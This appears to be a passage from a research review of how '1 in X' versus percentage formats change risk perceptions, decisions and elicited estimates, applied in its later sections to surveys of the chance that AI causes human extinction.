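| Cancel the trip | 605 | 30.8% ("10 in 130") | 39.3% ("1 in 13") | 1.45 (1.04 to 2.04) |
| Refuse the steroid | 605 | 41.2% ("5 in 100") | 53.0% ("1 in 20") | 1.61 (1.17 to 2.22) |
| Refuse the steroid, more representative sample | 702 | 56.6% ("10 in 200") | 57.6% ("1 in 20") | 1.04 (0.77 to 1.40) |

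The pooled odds ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 1.10 to 1.59. The effect was slightly larger among people who decided before rating the chance, so rating the chance first did not create it.

The third result, an apparent failure to replicate, is weak evidence against an effect on decisions. If the true odds ratio were 1.32, an experiment of that size would find a significant difference only about 45 percent of the time. The differences among the three odds ratios could also plausibly be due to chance (p is about 0.12).

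In the third experiment, Sirota and Juanchich put the decision on a separate page to see whether the effect would persist when people had to rely on memory. But the question repeated the ratio, so nobody had to remember it.

Education may influence how much the format affects choices. In the third experiment, the format had more effect on less educated people, and the difference was reversed among the better educated (p = 0.036). The first two experiments found no significant difference by education, and according to the paper's abstract, education did not change the effect. But all three estimates point in the same direction. Their average, weighted by precision, suggests that the format's odds ratio was about 0.63 times as large among the better educated, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.93. This figure is rough because the experiments drew the line between "less" and "better" educated in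 different places, but it fits the earlier finding that the format had a stronger effect on ratings among less educated pregnant women.

### How many extra decisions per hundred people?

The accepted manuscript of the 2019 paper states that the 1-in-X format led to 12 extra risk-avoiding decisions per 100 people. The paper's own results imply about 7. The manuscript compares these two shares:

- N-in-NX: 414 ÷ 951 = 43.5 percent
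- 1-in-X: 537 ÷ 961 = 55.9 percent

The second count appears to be a mistake. Adding 414 and 537 gives exactly 951, the size of the N-in-NX group, so 537 is probably the number of people in that group who did *not* avoid the risk. Weighting the differences in the table by the size of each experiment gives a lower figure:

(605 × 8.5 + 605 × 11.8 + 702 × 1.0) ÷ 1912 ≈ 6.8 percentage points

The pooled odds ratio of 1.32 leads to the same answer. A share of 43.5 percent corresponds to odds of 0.77, and multiplying by 1.32 gives odds of about 1.02, or 50.4 percent, which is 6.9 points higher. A 12-point difference would require an odds ratio of about 1.65, larger than in any of the three experiments. The estimate is still quite uncertain, because the interval for the odds ratio corresponds to a difference of roughly 2 to 11.5 points.

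The manuscript also lists the odds of avoiding the risk as 24 percent higher with the 1-in-X format, but an odds ratio of 1.32 means they were 32 percent higher. The published paper's abstract gives the odds ratio and neither of the other figures.

### Do people choose differently because the chance feels larger?

Sirota and Juanchich used a mediation analysis, which splits the format's influence on decisions into two parts. The indirect effect is the part that could pass through felt probability. They calculated it by multiplying how much the format raises ratings by how strongly ratings predict decisions among people who read the same format. The direct effect is the rest of the format's influence.

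In the trip experiment, the format's total effect on decisions was 0.37, measured as the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. The indirect effect, through felt probability, was 0.41, and the direct effect was 0.01. In the first steroid experiment, the total effect was 0.47, the indirect effect 0.38 and the direct effect 0.13. The indirect and direct effects don't add up exactly to the total in this type of model. The direct effect was not significant in either experiment, so the researchers concluded that felt probability fully explained the format's effect on decisions.

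The third experiment fits this account, although the researchers did not run the analysis on it. The format raised ratings by only 0.3 points on the eleven-point scale. Based on the first two experiments, a rise that small would produce an odds ratio of about 1.1, close to the observed 1.04.

"Fully" is too strong, though, because, as in the first malaria experiment, nothing changed felt probability separately from the format. Anxiety, for example, could lead someone both to give high ratings and to cancel trips. Half the participants in the first two experiments made their decision before rating the chance, and some may have chosen a rating that justified it. The interval for the direct effect in the steroid experiment also runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, which means that much of the format's influence could have been separate from the ratings.

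### Lotteries with real money

In Pighin and colleagues' £1 lotteries, participants had to pay to be cautious, whereas people can say they would cancel a trip without giving anything up. Participants earned 20 pence for a task of about two minutes, so the £1 they could lose was five times their basic pay.

The eight samples contained 1,039 people. In six of them, the certain loss equalled the lottery's average loss of 5 pence, so someone who cared only about the average would have been indifferent between the two. In the other two samples, the certain loss was 6 pence and 7 pence, which made the lottery better on average by 1 penny and 2 pence respectively.

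| Certain loss | How the lottery appeared | First question | Took the lottery, "1 in 20" | Took the lottery, "5 in 100" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5p | Chance only | Rating | 52% | 68% |
| 5p | Chance only | Choice | 60% | 75% |
| 5p | Tickets in a bowl | Rating | 44% | 62% |
| 5p | Tickets in a bowl | Choice | 29% | 46% |
| 5p | Tickets and icon array | Rating | 66% | 69% |
| 5p | Tickets and icon array | Choice | 47% | 68% |
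| 6p | Tickets and icon array | Choice | 55% | 73% |
| 7p | Tickets and icon array | Choice | 74% | 70% |

Four of the eight differences were significant on their own: both samples with tickets in a bowl, and the choice-first samples with an icon array and a certain loss of 5 or 6 pence. Pooling all eight gave a log odds ratio of 0.569, with an interval from 0.311 to 0.827. Converting it back gives:

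e^0.569 ≈ 1.77

The odds of choosing the certain loss were about 1.77 times as high for people who read "1 in 20", with an interval from 1.36 to 2.29. Pighin and colleagues describe the gap as 15 to 21 percentage points, but that range leaves out the sample with a 7-pence loss and the 3-point gap among people who saw an icon array and rated the chance first.

This 3-point gap matters for the link between ratings and choices. The evidence that an icon array reduces the effect on ratings but not on choices comes from separate groups of people. Those who rated the chance gave similar ratings in both formats and then made similar choices, as we would expect if felt probability drives decisions. Perhaps answering the rating question made them study the picture more carefully. The difference between the two icon-array samples with a 5-pence loss might also be due to chance, because their odds ratios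 do not differ significantly (p ≈ 0.17).

The format may also have made some people less comfortable with taking the risk. In the five samples where people chose first, they then rated their confidence in the choice. In all five, lottery players who had read "1 in 20" were less confident on average than those who had read the percentage, significantly so in two. These comparisons include only people who took the lottery, so the two groups may differ in other ways. But if "1 in 20" had put off the most hesitant people, the remaining players should have been more confident.

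### What happened when the lottery was the better deal

When the certain loss was 6 pence, 45 percent of people who read "1 in 20" still chose it, compared with 27 percent of those who read "5 in 100". People who dislike risk may reasonably pay an extra penny to avoid a gamble, but the wording shouldn't affect how many are willing to do so.

The difference disappeared when the certain loss was 7 pence. In the three choice-first samples with an icon array, the share of "5 in 100" readers who took the lottery stayed near 70 percent regardless of the size of the certain loss, while the share of "1 in 20" readers who took it rose from 47 to 55 and then 74 percent as the certain loss increased. One interpretation is that "1 in 20" made the lottery less attractive by the equivalent of between one and two pence, so a two-penny advantage offset the effect.

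The evidence for such a cut-off is weak. Pighin and colleagues tested whether the format's effect changed with the price of the certain loss, and the interaction was not significant (p = 0.103). The interval for the odds ratio at 7 pence runs from about 0.4 to 1.8, which just includes the pooled estimate of 1.77. Across all eight samples, the results varied no more than chance would predict. The researchers also ran the studies at different times, so they did not randomly assign people to prices.

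The description of the lottery seemed to matter more than the number format. Among people who chose first and faced a 5-pence loss, 68 percent of those who read only the chance of losing took the lottery, compared with 38 percent of those who read about tickets in a bowl. That is a gap of 30 points, while the equivalent gap between the two number formats was 17 points. However, the comparison of descriptions relies on studies from different times.

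To compare these results with the health decisions, we can convert odds ratios to standard deviations by multiplying the log odds ratio by √3 ÷ π, or about 0.55. This assumes that each yes-or-no decision reflects an underlying tendency with a bell-shaped distribution.

| Experiments | Effect on decisions, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of cancelling a trip, 2018 | 0.17 |
| Imagined health decisions, 2019 | 0.15 |
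| £1 lotteries | 0.31 |

In the 2019 experiments, the effect on decisions was less than half the 0.36 effect on ratings. This makes sense because people making a decision also weigh how much they want the trip or need the drug. The estimated effect was larger for lotteries than for health decisions, but the difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.07). The effect seems to persist when real money is at stake, at least for small sums.

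### Travel during the pandemic

The 2019 experiments and the £1 lotteries compared one ratio with another. Savadori, Tokarchuk and colleagues also tested percentages in *The impact of infection risk communication format on tourism travel intentions* (2023). In two experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic, 1,219 people read the infection rate at a destination as a raw number, a percentage, an N-in-NX ratio or a 1-in-X ratio. For example, some read that "1 in 3811" people had tested positive and others that "26 out of 100,000" had.

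People were significantly less willing to travel after reading a 1-in-X ratio than after reading an N-in-NX ratio or a percentage. They were most willing after reading a percentage. On this evidence, changing "10 percent" to "1 in 10" could affect intentions more than changing "10 in 100" to "1 in 10".

But 26 in 100,000 is 0.026 percent. A percentage with that many zeros may seem negligible, unlike "10 percent", so the choice between percentages and ratios might matter less for larger chances. Ancker and colleagues found only two usable health experiments on whether percentages and ratios such as "10 in 100" affect intentions or behaviour differently. Their results conflicted, and the reviewers judged the evidence insufficient.

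The reviewers rate the evidence that the 1-in-X format affects intentions as moderate. That grade is based on three findings, two of which showed an effect, and excludes the 2019 experiments. They also warn that research on number formats has measured perceptions far more often than behaviour. Apart from the £1 lotteries, the main example with real money is an experiment in which people chose between two charity campaigns, but those donors saw both formats side by side.

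### Decisions about a danger that everyone shares

None of these experiments asked people whether they would support a law or a treaty, and none described a catastrophe that would affect everyone. The closest is an Italian study by Priolo, Vacondio and colleagues, who gave 604 people the death rate from COVID-19 in one of six formats, including 1-in-X and percentage. They measured emotional reactions, perceived risk and intentions to take protective measures. COVID-19 threatened whole populations, but taking protective measures is different from supporting a policy.

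The difference matters because a traveller can avoid the risk of catching malaria in Kenya by cancelling the trip, while a voter who supports a limit on AI development has little influence over whether AI causes human extinction. The voter may also doubt that the limit would work, and making the chance of extinction feel larger would not remove that doubt.

The effect also depends on how many people are close to undecided. Suppose a format moves everyone's willingness to act by 0.15 standard deviations. If half would have acted anyway, about 6 more in every 100 will now act, but if 95 percent would have acted anyway, only about 1 more in every 100 will. Many people had no settled view about an imaginary steroid or a 5-pence loss, but people may have firmer opinions about regulating AI.

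Researchers could test whether the format changes people's choices by telling one group that AI has a "1 in 10" chance of causing human extinction, telling another that the chance is "10 percent", and asking both whether they support the same policy. If about half of people support it, the experiment would need around 800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 7-point difference in support.

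## How does the format affect comparing two chances or following a change?

In most of the experiments so far, people judged one chance at a time. Someone reading about extinction risk from AI may see several, because researchers disagree or one has revised an earlier estimate. People make more mistakes when they work with chances in the 1-in-X format. They also tend to see a larger change between two chances in that format, at least when both are small.

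### Telling which chance is larger

Unlike a larger percentage, a larger X in a 1-in-X ratio means a smaller chance. For example, 1 in 500 is 0.2 percent, while 1 in 700 is about 0.14 percent. Schneider and colleagues warn that some readers may think 1 in 700 is more likely because 700 is more than 500.

*A Test of Numeric Formats for Communicating Risk Probabilities* (Cuite, Weinstein and colleagues, 2008) tested how well people work with each format. The researchers recruited 16,133 visitors to a cancer-related website, with a participation rate of 36 percent. Each person read an imaginary scenario and carried out two operations on the risks in it. The six operations tested across three waves of participants were comparing, halving, tripling and adding risks, and two the researchers called "sequence" and "tradeoff".

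People answered correctly 57 percent of the time with percentages, 55 percent with ratios such as "12 in 100" and 45 percent with ratios such as "1 in 8". The sample is so large that chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of ten points or more. But the totals combine all six operations, and the differences between formats varied by operation, so we can't tell from them how many people would choose 1 in 700 over 1 in 500.

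One likely reason for the lower score is that a larger bottom number means a smaller risk. To triple a risk of 1 in 30, a person has to divide 30 by 3, which gives 1 in 10. Someone who multiplies instead gets 1 in 90, a ninth of the correct answer.

Averaging causes a similar problem. If one researcher puts the chance of extinction at 10 percent and another at 50 percent, the average is 30 percent. A reader who sees "1 in 10" and "1 in 2" might average the 10 and the 2 and get 1 in 6, or about 17 percent.

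A systematic review of health research, *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), supports part of this result. It reports strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from ratios whose denominator is a power of ten, such as "25 in 100" and "5 in 100", than from other formats, including "1 in 4" and "1 in 20". Four of the five findings behind this conclusion favoured these ratios, and one of the four came from Cuite and colleagues. The fifth, from a small study, showed no difference between these ratios and percentages.

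How percentages rank is less clear. Benda and colleagues conclude that they are harder to calculate with than ratios such as "25 in 100", but Cuite and colleagues found almost equal accuracy for the two formats across their six operations. In another large study that the reviewers describe, people answered questions about pairs of chances better when they saw percentages. In both formats the bottom number can stay the same, so a reader only has to compare the top numbers.

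### Judging the size of a change

A reader who knows which of two chances is larger may still misjudge how far apart they are. *The 1-in-X effect in perceptions of risk likelihood differences* (Suk, Hwang and Jeong, 2022) reports six experiments, with 2,254 people, that compared 1-in-X ratios with ratios whose bottom number was a fixed power of ten. People saw a larger difference between two risks in the 1-in-X format, whether the risk was rising or falling, and the effect was stronger for lower risks. The format also affected their intentions, how much they were willing to pay and which cause they chose for a donation.

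In the donation experiment described by Pighin and colleagues, participants could give away part of the money they had earned earlier in the study. They read about two campaigns to treat neglected patients, each for a different illness. One campaign would cut the death rate "from 1 in 181 to 1 in 667" and the other "from 55 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000". Both rates fall from about 0.55 to 0.15 percent. More participants chose the campaign described in the 1-in-X format, and it received larger donations on average.

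Donors saw both formats side by side, the arrangement in which researchers have usually found ratio bias. The illness that killed 55 in 10,000 attracted fewer donations, although it should have seemed worse if people simply followed the larger top numbers. Perhaps this was because donors were comparing two changes rather than two single chances.

The donations alone don't prove that the reduction looked larger, because "1 in 181" may have made the illness itself seem more common, giving people a reason to donate even if both reductions looked equal. Stronger evidence comes from the experiments in which Suk and colleagues measured the perceived difference between risks.

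### Immigration in Trento

Suk and colleagues compared two kinds of ratio. *Numerical format and public perception of foreign immigration growth rates* extended the question to percentages. In spring 2019, researchers invited 2,008 adults from the municipal register of Trento, in northern Italy, to take a survey, and 27 percent responded. Some read that foreign immigrants had increased from "1 per 40 inhabitants" in 2001 to "1 per 15 inhabitants" in 2011. Others read that the rate had risen from 2.5 to 6.6 percent. A total of 534 people then rated how large the increase was.

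| Rating of the increase | 1-in-X format (277 people) | Percentage format (257 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Low | 5.1% | 10.9% |
| Neither high nor low | 17.7% | 34.2% |
| High | 43.7% | 35.0% |
| Very high | 32.9% | 19.1% |

In the 1-in-X group, 76.5 percent called the increase "high" or "very high", compared with 54.1 percent in the percentage group. The odds ratio is 2.77, with a 95 percent interval from 1.92 to 4.03.

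The researchers combined "high" and "very high" because that cut-off maximised the effect, so their headline figure is somewhat inflated. But the effect does not depend on that choice. Counting only "very high" gives an odds ratio of about 2.1, and counting everything from "neither high nor low" upwards gives about 2.2. Scoring the answers from 1 to 5 gives averages of 4.03 and 3.61, a gap of 0.46 standard deviations.

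In both formats, people with a more negative view of immigration thought the increase was larger than others did. The format still affected the judgments of people with positive and negative views alike. In the researchers' model, about 56 percent of people who scored 4 out of 5 for tolerance of immigration would call the increase high or very high in the 1-in-X format, compared with 25 percent in the percentage format. Numeracy, scientific and economic knowledge, and political worldview did not significantly change the format's effect either.

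This study has a weakness similar to the donation experiment's. If "1 per 15" feels like more immigrants than "6.6%", a person might call the increase high because the final level seems high. The gap of 0.46 is close to the 0.42 that the 2014 meta-analysis found for single chances, so the ordinary 1-in-X effect could explain much of it. The researchers also did not preregister the study, and they asked about a share of the population, which is a known fact, rather than the chance of an uncertain event.

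### Following the number that changes

Suk and colleagues attribute their results to which part of the ratio changes. In the 1-in-X format only the bottom number changes, while in a percentage or a ratio out of 10,000 only the top number does. If people judge a change by the difference between the two numbers they see, the cut in the death rate would seem larger in the 1-in-X format, where the difference is 486 (from 181 to 667), than in the ratio out of 10,000, where it is 40 (from 55 to 15).

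This explanation can't account for the ordinary 1-in-X effect because, as Pighin and colleagues point out, someone who reads only one chance has no change to follow.

The explanation does make exact predictions about changes. A chance of p percent is 1 in X, where

X = 100 ÷ p

Suppose the chance rises from p₁ to p₂ percent. The percentage moves by p₂ − p₁, while the bottom number falls by

100 ÷ p₁ − 100 ÷ p₂ = 100 × (p₂ − p₁) ÷ (p₁ × p₂)

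Dividing this by the change in the percentage gives

100 ÷ (p₁ × p₂)

The bottom number therefore changes by more than the percentage does only if p₁ × p₂ is less than 100. That is always true when both chances are below 10 percent and never true when both are above it. When one is below and the other above, it depends on the two values.

| Change in percent | The same change as 1-in-X | Percentage moves by | Bottom number moves by | Predicted to look larger as |
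|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 50 | 1 | 50 | 1-in-X |
| 5 to 10 | 1 in 20 to 1 in 10 | 5 | 10 | 1-in-X |
| 5 to 20 | 1 in 20 to 1 in 5 | 15 | 15 | Neither |
| 10 to 20 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 5 | 10 | 5 | Percentage |
| 10 to 25 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 4 | 15 | 6 | Percentage |

The last column is a prediction from the explanation, not an experimental finding, and it covers only the direction of the effect, not its size. In Trento, the bottom number changed by 25 and the percentage by about 4, but people did not judge the increase to be six times as large.

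For ratios with another fixed bottom number, the prediction depends on that number. The cut in the death rate could also be written as "from 5,500 in 1,000,000 to 1,500 in 1,000,000". The top number would then change by 4,000, far more than the change of 486 in the 1-in-X version, so the 1-in-X version should look like the smaller reduction. If donors still preferred the 1-in-X campaign, that would be evidence against the explanation.

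### Does the effect reverse above 10 percent?

The Trento researchers proposed the reversal as a hypothesis for future work. They suggested that a rise from 10 to 20 percent would probably look larger than a rise from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5. According to their summary, Suk and colleagues found that the effect weakened above 10 percent but did not reverse.

The weakening fits the explanation, but the lack of a reversal suggests that the explanation is incomplete. The Trento researchers think the "1" may also provoke a stronger emotional response, so the 1-in-X format would still have the larger effect even when its bottom number changes less. Savadori and Pighin's tests of empathy give little support to one version of that idea. But any cause of the ordinary 1-in-X effect could produce the same pattern if people judge a change partly by how high the final chance feels.

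People may also compare numbers by dividing instead of subtracting. A rise from 10 to 25 percent multiplies the chance by 2.5, and going from 1 in 10 to 1 in 4 divides the bottom number by 2.5, so someone who divides would see the same change in both formats. If some readers subtract and others divide, the average effect would be smaller than you would expect from the table, both above and below 10 percent.

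The COVID-19 experiment by Freeman and colleagues offers an indirect check, because each participant rated several chances in one format. The "1 in x" group rated the risks higher than the percentage group by a similar amount at every level from 1 to 20 percent, so the distance between any two of those levels on the slider differed by no more than about 5 points between the formats. If people judged differences by how far the number moves, the "1 in x" group should have put 1 and 5 percent much further apart than the percentage group did, because the bottom number drops from 100 to 20 while the percentage rises by only 4. But participants were rating individual risks, and nobody asked them how large the differences were. People may follow the moving number only when a question or sentence directs them to the change.

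*From numerical to empathy*, a 2025 study of communication between doctors and patients, found that for single chances, the 1-in-X format raised estimates of small ones by 12.9 on the study's measure of bias and lowered estimates of large ones by 13.7. The second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 1.4 to 26.1. People judging single chances aren't following a changing number, but the result could be similar. If the format makes small chances feel larger and large ones feel smaller, the felt difference between them should shrink. Sirota and colleagues, however, saw no such pattern in 2018 for chances of up to a third.

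If the explanation holds for estimates of extinction risk, the format should matter most when the estimates are low. A researcher who raised their estimate from 1 to 2 percent would seem to have changed their mind much more if a journalist wrote "from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50". The explanation predicts no difference for an increase from 5 to 20 percent.

Rounding can also hide a change. Estimates of 12 and 13 percent both become "1 in 8" when X is a whole number. Among very small chances, rounding to whole percentages hides differences that the 1-in-X format shows, because 1 in 500 and 1 in 700 both become 0 percent.

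## What happens when people state their own chance of extinction in each format?

In most of the experiments so far, people read a chance that someone else had written down. When researchers instead ask people for their own number, which is called elicitation, the way they ask can change the answer enormously. In one survey, the median answer for the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 percent. When the same people saw examples of rare events and answered with a 1-in-X ratio, the median was 1 in 30 million. The examples and the ratio were introduced together, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from the format.

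### The tournament's public survey

The Forecasting Research Institute collected these answers alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The tournament's 169 forecasters were 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Williams, writing with the institute, describes the separate public sample of 912 people as college graduates "largely from the UK and US". They were recruited through the survey website Prolific.

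In a follow-up, the institute showed participants ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000), and a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10,000,000). Participants then estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 by filling in X in "1-in-X".

| Who answered, and how | Extinction from any cause (median) | Extinction caused by AI (median) |
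|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, percentage | 1% | 0.38% |
| Experts, percentage | 6% | 3% |
| Public, percentage | 5% | 2% |
| Public, 1-in-X with examples | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

The public's median for AI fell from 2 percent, or 1 in 50, to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. The median for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000. Both drops are nearly six orders of magnitude. Taken literally, the lower AI figure means the typical participant thought AI less likely to end humanity than a random newborn is to become president.

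We can't tell from a fall in the median how many people changed their minds. Suppose that 49 of 100 people first answer 1 percent, 3 answer 2 percent and 48 answer 20 percent, so the median is 2 percent. If the 52 people with the lowest answers switch to 1 in 30 million and the other 48 don't move, the median becomes 1 in 30 million, but the average only falls from about 10.2 to 9.6 percent. The actual fall in the median could therefore have come mostly from people whose first answer was already low.

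Another question in the public survey gives a rough check on the two sets of answers. Williams reports that when the institute asked for the year in which humans would go extinct, the public's median was 2500. If the risk were the same every year and reached 50 percent in 2500, the chance of extinction between 2022 and 2100 would be

1 − 0.5^(78 ÷ 478) ≈ 11 percent

A chance of 1 in 15 million over the same 78 years would instead put the halfway point about 800 million years away. People may expect the danger to grow after 2100, and some may have just imagined a disaster and guessed its date. But the answer about years is far closer to 5 percent than to 1 in 15 million, so it would be a mistake to treat the smaller number as participants' real belief.

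### Why stated chances can fall in a format that makes risks feel larger

People give lower answers in the 1-in-X format, although the 1-in-X effect might seem to predict higher ones, since "1 in 10" feels larger than "10 percent".

People stating a chance start with a feeling and look for a number to match it, which is the reverse of what readers do when they see a number. If every chance feels larger in the 1-in-X format, people using that format can express the same feeling with a smaller chance.

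In an invented case, "10 percent" feels like a 4 on a seven-point scale, "1 in 10" like a 4.5, and "1 in 12" like a 4. Someone whose sense of the danger is a 4 will answer "10 percent" when asked for a percentage and "1 in 12", or about 8.3 percent, when asked for a 1-in-X ratio. People in experiments by Slovic and colleagues and by Freeman and colleagues likewise gave lower estimates with ratios out of a fixed number than with percentages.

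This explains the direction of the fall in the tournament survey, but the effect is far too small to account for most of it. In Sirota and colleagues' 2018 experiments, numerical estimates were only about 1.1 times as high after a 1-in-X ratio as after an N-in-NX ratio. Even if the 1-in-X format made a chance feel ten times as large, an estimate of 2 percent would become 1 in 500, not 1 in 30 million.

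### What else could have lowered the answers?

Separating the effect of the format from the effect of the examples would take four versions of the question. The public survey and its follow-up used two of them:

| | Without examples | With examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 2% | Not asked |
| 1-in-X | Not asked | 1 in 30 million |

The institute also asked the same people twice instead of randomly assigning them to one version. Some may have taken the second question as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

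One possible cause is that small percentages are awkward to write, but this can explain at most part of the effect. Someone who thinks only in whole numbers has no option between 0 and 1 percent, so they may write "1 percent" for anything from 1 in 100 to 1 in a billion. Schneider and colleagues suggest using ratios for chances below 1 percent because percentages that small need decimals. The survey form accepted decimals, though, and many people used them. The public's median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001 percent. Rounding up to 1 percent also can't explain why anyone would answer 4 or 5 percent when they meant one in a million.

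People may use small percentages loosely, as they use the word "unlikely". Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the institute's report on the tournament, takes this view in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He suspects that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2 percent and 1 in 300,000. As an example, he recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and then, by his paraphrase, put the chance of extinction at "maybe like 15%".

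The examples could also have pulled answers down through anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to move towards a number the person has just seen. In a later test, the institute removed the lowest examples from the list, and several people chose the lowest one that remained. Karger doesn't know whether this was poor judgment or a way of saying that the risk is very low. Either way, their answers depended on where the list ended. A person who always picks the lowest example will give an answer 100 times as large if the list ends at 1 in 300,000 instead of 1 in 30 million.

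The 1-in-X format might suggest small chances even without examples. People mostly see percentages in election forecasts and weather reports, where the chances are rarely tiny, and 1-in-X ratios in discussions of lotteries and lightning. They may therefore expect a large number after "1 in". Some participants might also have mistakenly entered a large X to express a large danger. Cuite and colleagues found more mistakes with 1-in-X ratios, although nobody in that experiment had to come up with a chance themselves.

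An example can also make an estimate more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that a person in the United States dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, but after hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, raised the estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true value of about 1 in 50,000. The example helped because Rodriguez could compare two familiar causes of death. It's much less obvious how the frequency of lightning deaths should inform a judgment about AI.

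Randomly assigning people to one of the four versions would show which explanation matters most. If the format is responsible, people should give much lower answers in the 1-in-X format whether or not they see examples. If the examples are responsible, listing lightning deaths as "0.0003%" should lower percentage answers about as much. Varying the examples would also help, because a list that runs only from 1 in 2 to 1 in 100 should not pull anyone towards 1 in 30 million.

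### Would experts' answers fall as far?

Some critics have asked whether high estimates of extinction risk are just an artefact of asking for percentages. This matters most for the experts' estimates, because people often cite their medians as a reason to take the danger seriously. One of the institute's researchers, speaking personally, replied that the effect was probably weaker in the tournament itself. The researcher reasoned that most of the experts had already formed views, so the question would influence their answers less, and that superforecasters should be more fluent with probabilities than the public.

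The superforecasters' answers give this reply some support. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001 percent, or 1 in a million, so answering in percentages did not stop them from giving very small chances. The AI experts' median for 2100 halved from 6 to 3 percent over months of debate, which is much smaller than a drop by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

Even experts' answers depend on how a question is worded, though. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, a 2017 survey of AI researchers, used two versions of its questions about the future. Some asked for the year by which an event would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of having happened, and others asked for the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 or 50 years. A person with consistent beliefs would give matching answers, but the paper reports that the version made a difference for every prediction. It dealt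 with this by averaging the two. In Slovic and colleagues' study, clinicians' estimates also depended on the answer scale.

The format could matter for experts even if it affected them much less than the public. If it reduced the AI experts' median of 3 percent by a factor of 10,000, a sixtieth of the factor for the public, their median would be about 1 in 330,000. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Karger, the institute had not yet tried the 1-in-X question on experts or superforecasters.

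We also can't easily check which set of answers is more accurate. Even if 35 unrelated events each had a 2 percent chance, there would be an almost even chance that none of them happened, and human extinction can't be observed repeatedly. Accuracy on other questions has not settled the matter either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a later review of the tournament, found no correlation between accuracy on short-run questions and beliefs about existential risk.

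Researchers can still test ways of asking on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning. Karger described such an experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. It had only a few hundred participants at that point, and Karger did not know whether the result would hold up. A method that works for lightning might still fail for extinction, which has no past frequency to learn from.

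### Words, percentages and answer bands

Answers also differ widely in surveys that don't use the 1-in-X format. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults to say in words how likely AI was to cause human extinction. It estimated that 46 percent of the population would say "not at all likely" for the next 50 years, and 22 percent at least moderately likely.

Six weeks later, Rethink Priorities asked another 2,407 adults for the percentage chance of extinction from AI by 2100. It estimated that only about 13 percent of the population would answer zero and that half would give 15 percent or more. The two questions aren't equivalent, because the later date allows more time for a catastrophe, but many people who would call extinction "not at all likely" still seem willing to give it a percentage above zero.

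The percentage answers also varied widely. The most common answer was about 1 percent, the median was 15 percent and the average was 26 percent, because a minority gave very high numbers. A journalist could accurately report the public's estimate as about "1 in 100", "1 in 7" or "1 in 4", depending on which figure they chose. For this reason, Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution. It also warns that people may not fully understand what their percentages imply.

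The tournament's public survey also asked for percentages and covered the period to 2100, yet its median was 2 percent, not 15. Its respondents were college graduates, while Rethink Priorities adjusted its results to represent all US adults. News about AI had changed a great deal by June 2023, and the June survey also asked about a public statement warning of extinction from AI. Percentages from two surveys can therefore differ widely for reasons unrelated to the number format.

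Naming AI in the question also matters. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years. An estimated 9 percent of the public would mention AI. In an earlier YouGov poll that listed causes, about 17 percent chose it. Picking more causes can't explain the higher figure, because most people in the YouGov poll seem to have picked only two. Perhaps some people don't think of AI until they see it on a list, or worry that mentioning it unprompted would look silly.

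Answer bands, which ask people to tick a range, bring a different problem. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Soares, who argues that advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. The question covered both extinction and a similarly permanent loss of human power, and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. The seven bands were:

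- under 5 percent
- 5 to 20 percent
- 20 to 40 percent
- 40 to 60 percent
- 60 to 80 percent
- 80 to 95 percent
- above 95 percent

Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median rose from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. Kestin and Soares calculated averages by counting each answer as the midpoint of its band, and the average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent.

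Someone who ticked bands at random would average 50 percent on this scale, almost exactly the audience's average before the talk. This match doesn't mean the audience answered at random, since most had chosen to hear a talk about this danger and 93 percent already agreed that reducing it should be a global priority. But four of the seven bands lie above 40 percent, and the middle one is labeled "roughly a coin flip", so a person with only a vague sense of the risk could easily choose it. AI researchers who typed their own number in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5 percent. Kestin and Soares list the bands among several possible reasons for the gap between the audience and the researchers, along with the self-selected audience, the "unimpeded" wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

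The bands also hide differences among low answers. A person who believes the chance is 1 in 30 million has to tick "under 5 percent", which counts as 2.5 percent in the average, or 750,000 times the chance they believe. The bands can't explain why answers rose after the talk, because people used the same ones both times, but they do affect the size of the rise. Moving up one band from the lowest adds 10 points to a person's score, while moving from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band adds 20.

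## How should a stated chance of AI causing extinction be written?

In a neutral report, a percentage is the best default. The report should also state who made the estimate, what outcome they meant and what period it covers. Omitting any of these can mislead readers more than the choice between "10 percent" and "1 in 10".

### How experts and journalists write it now

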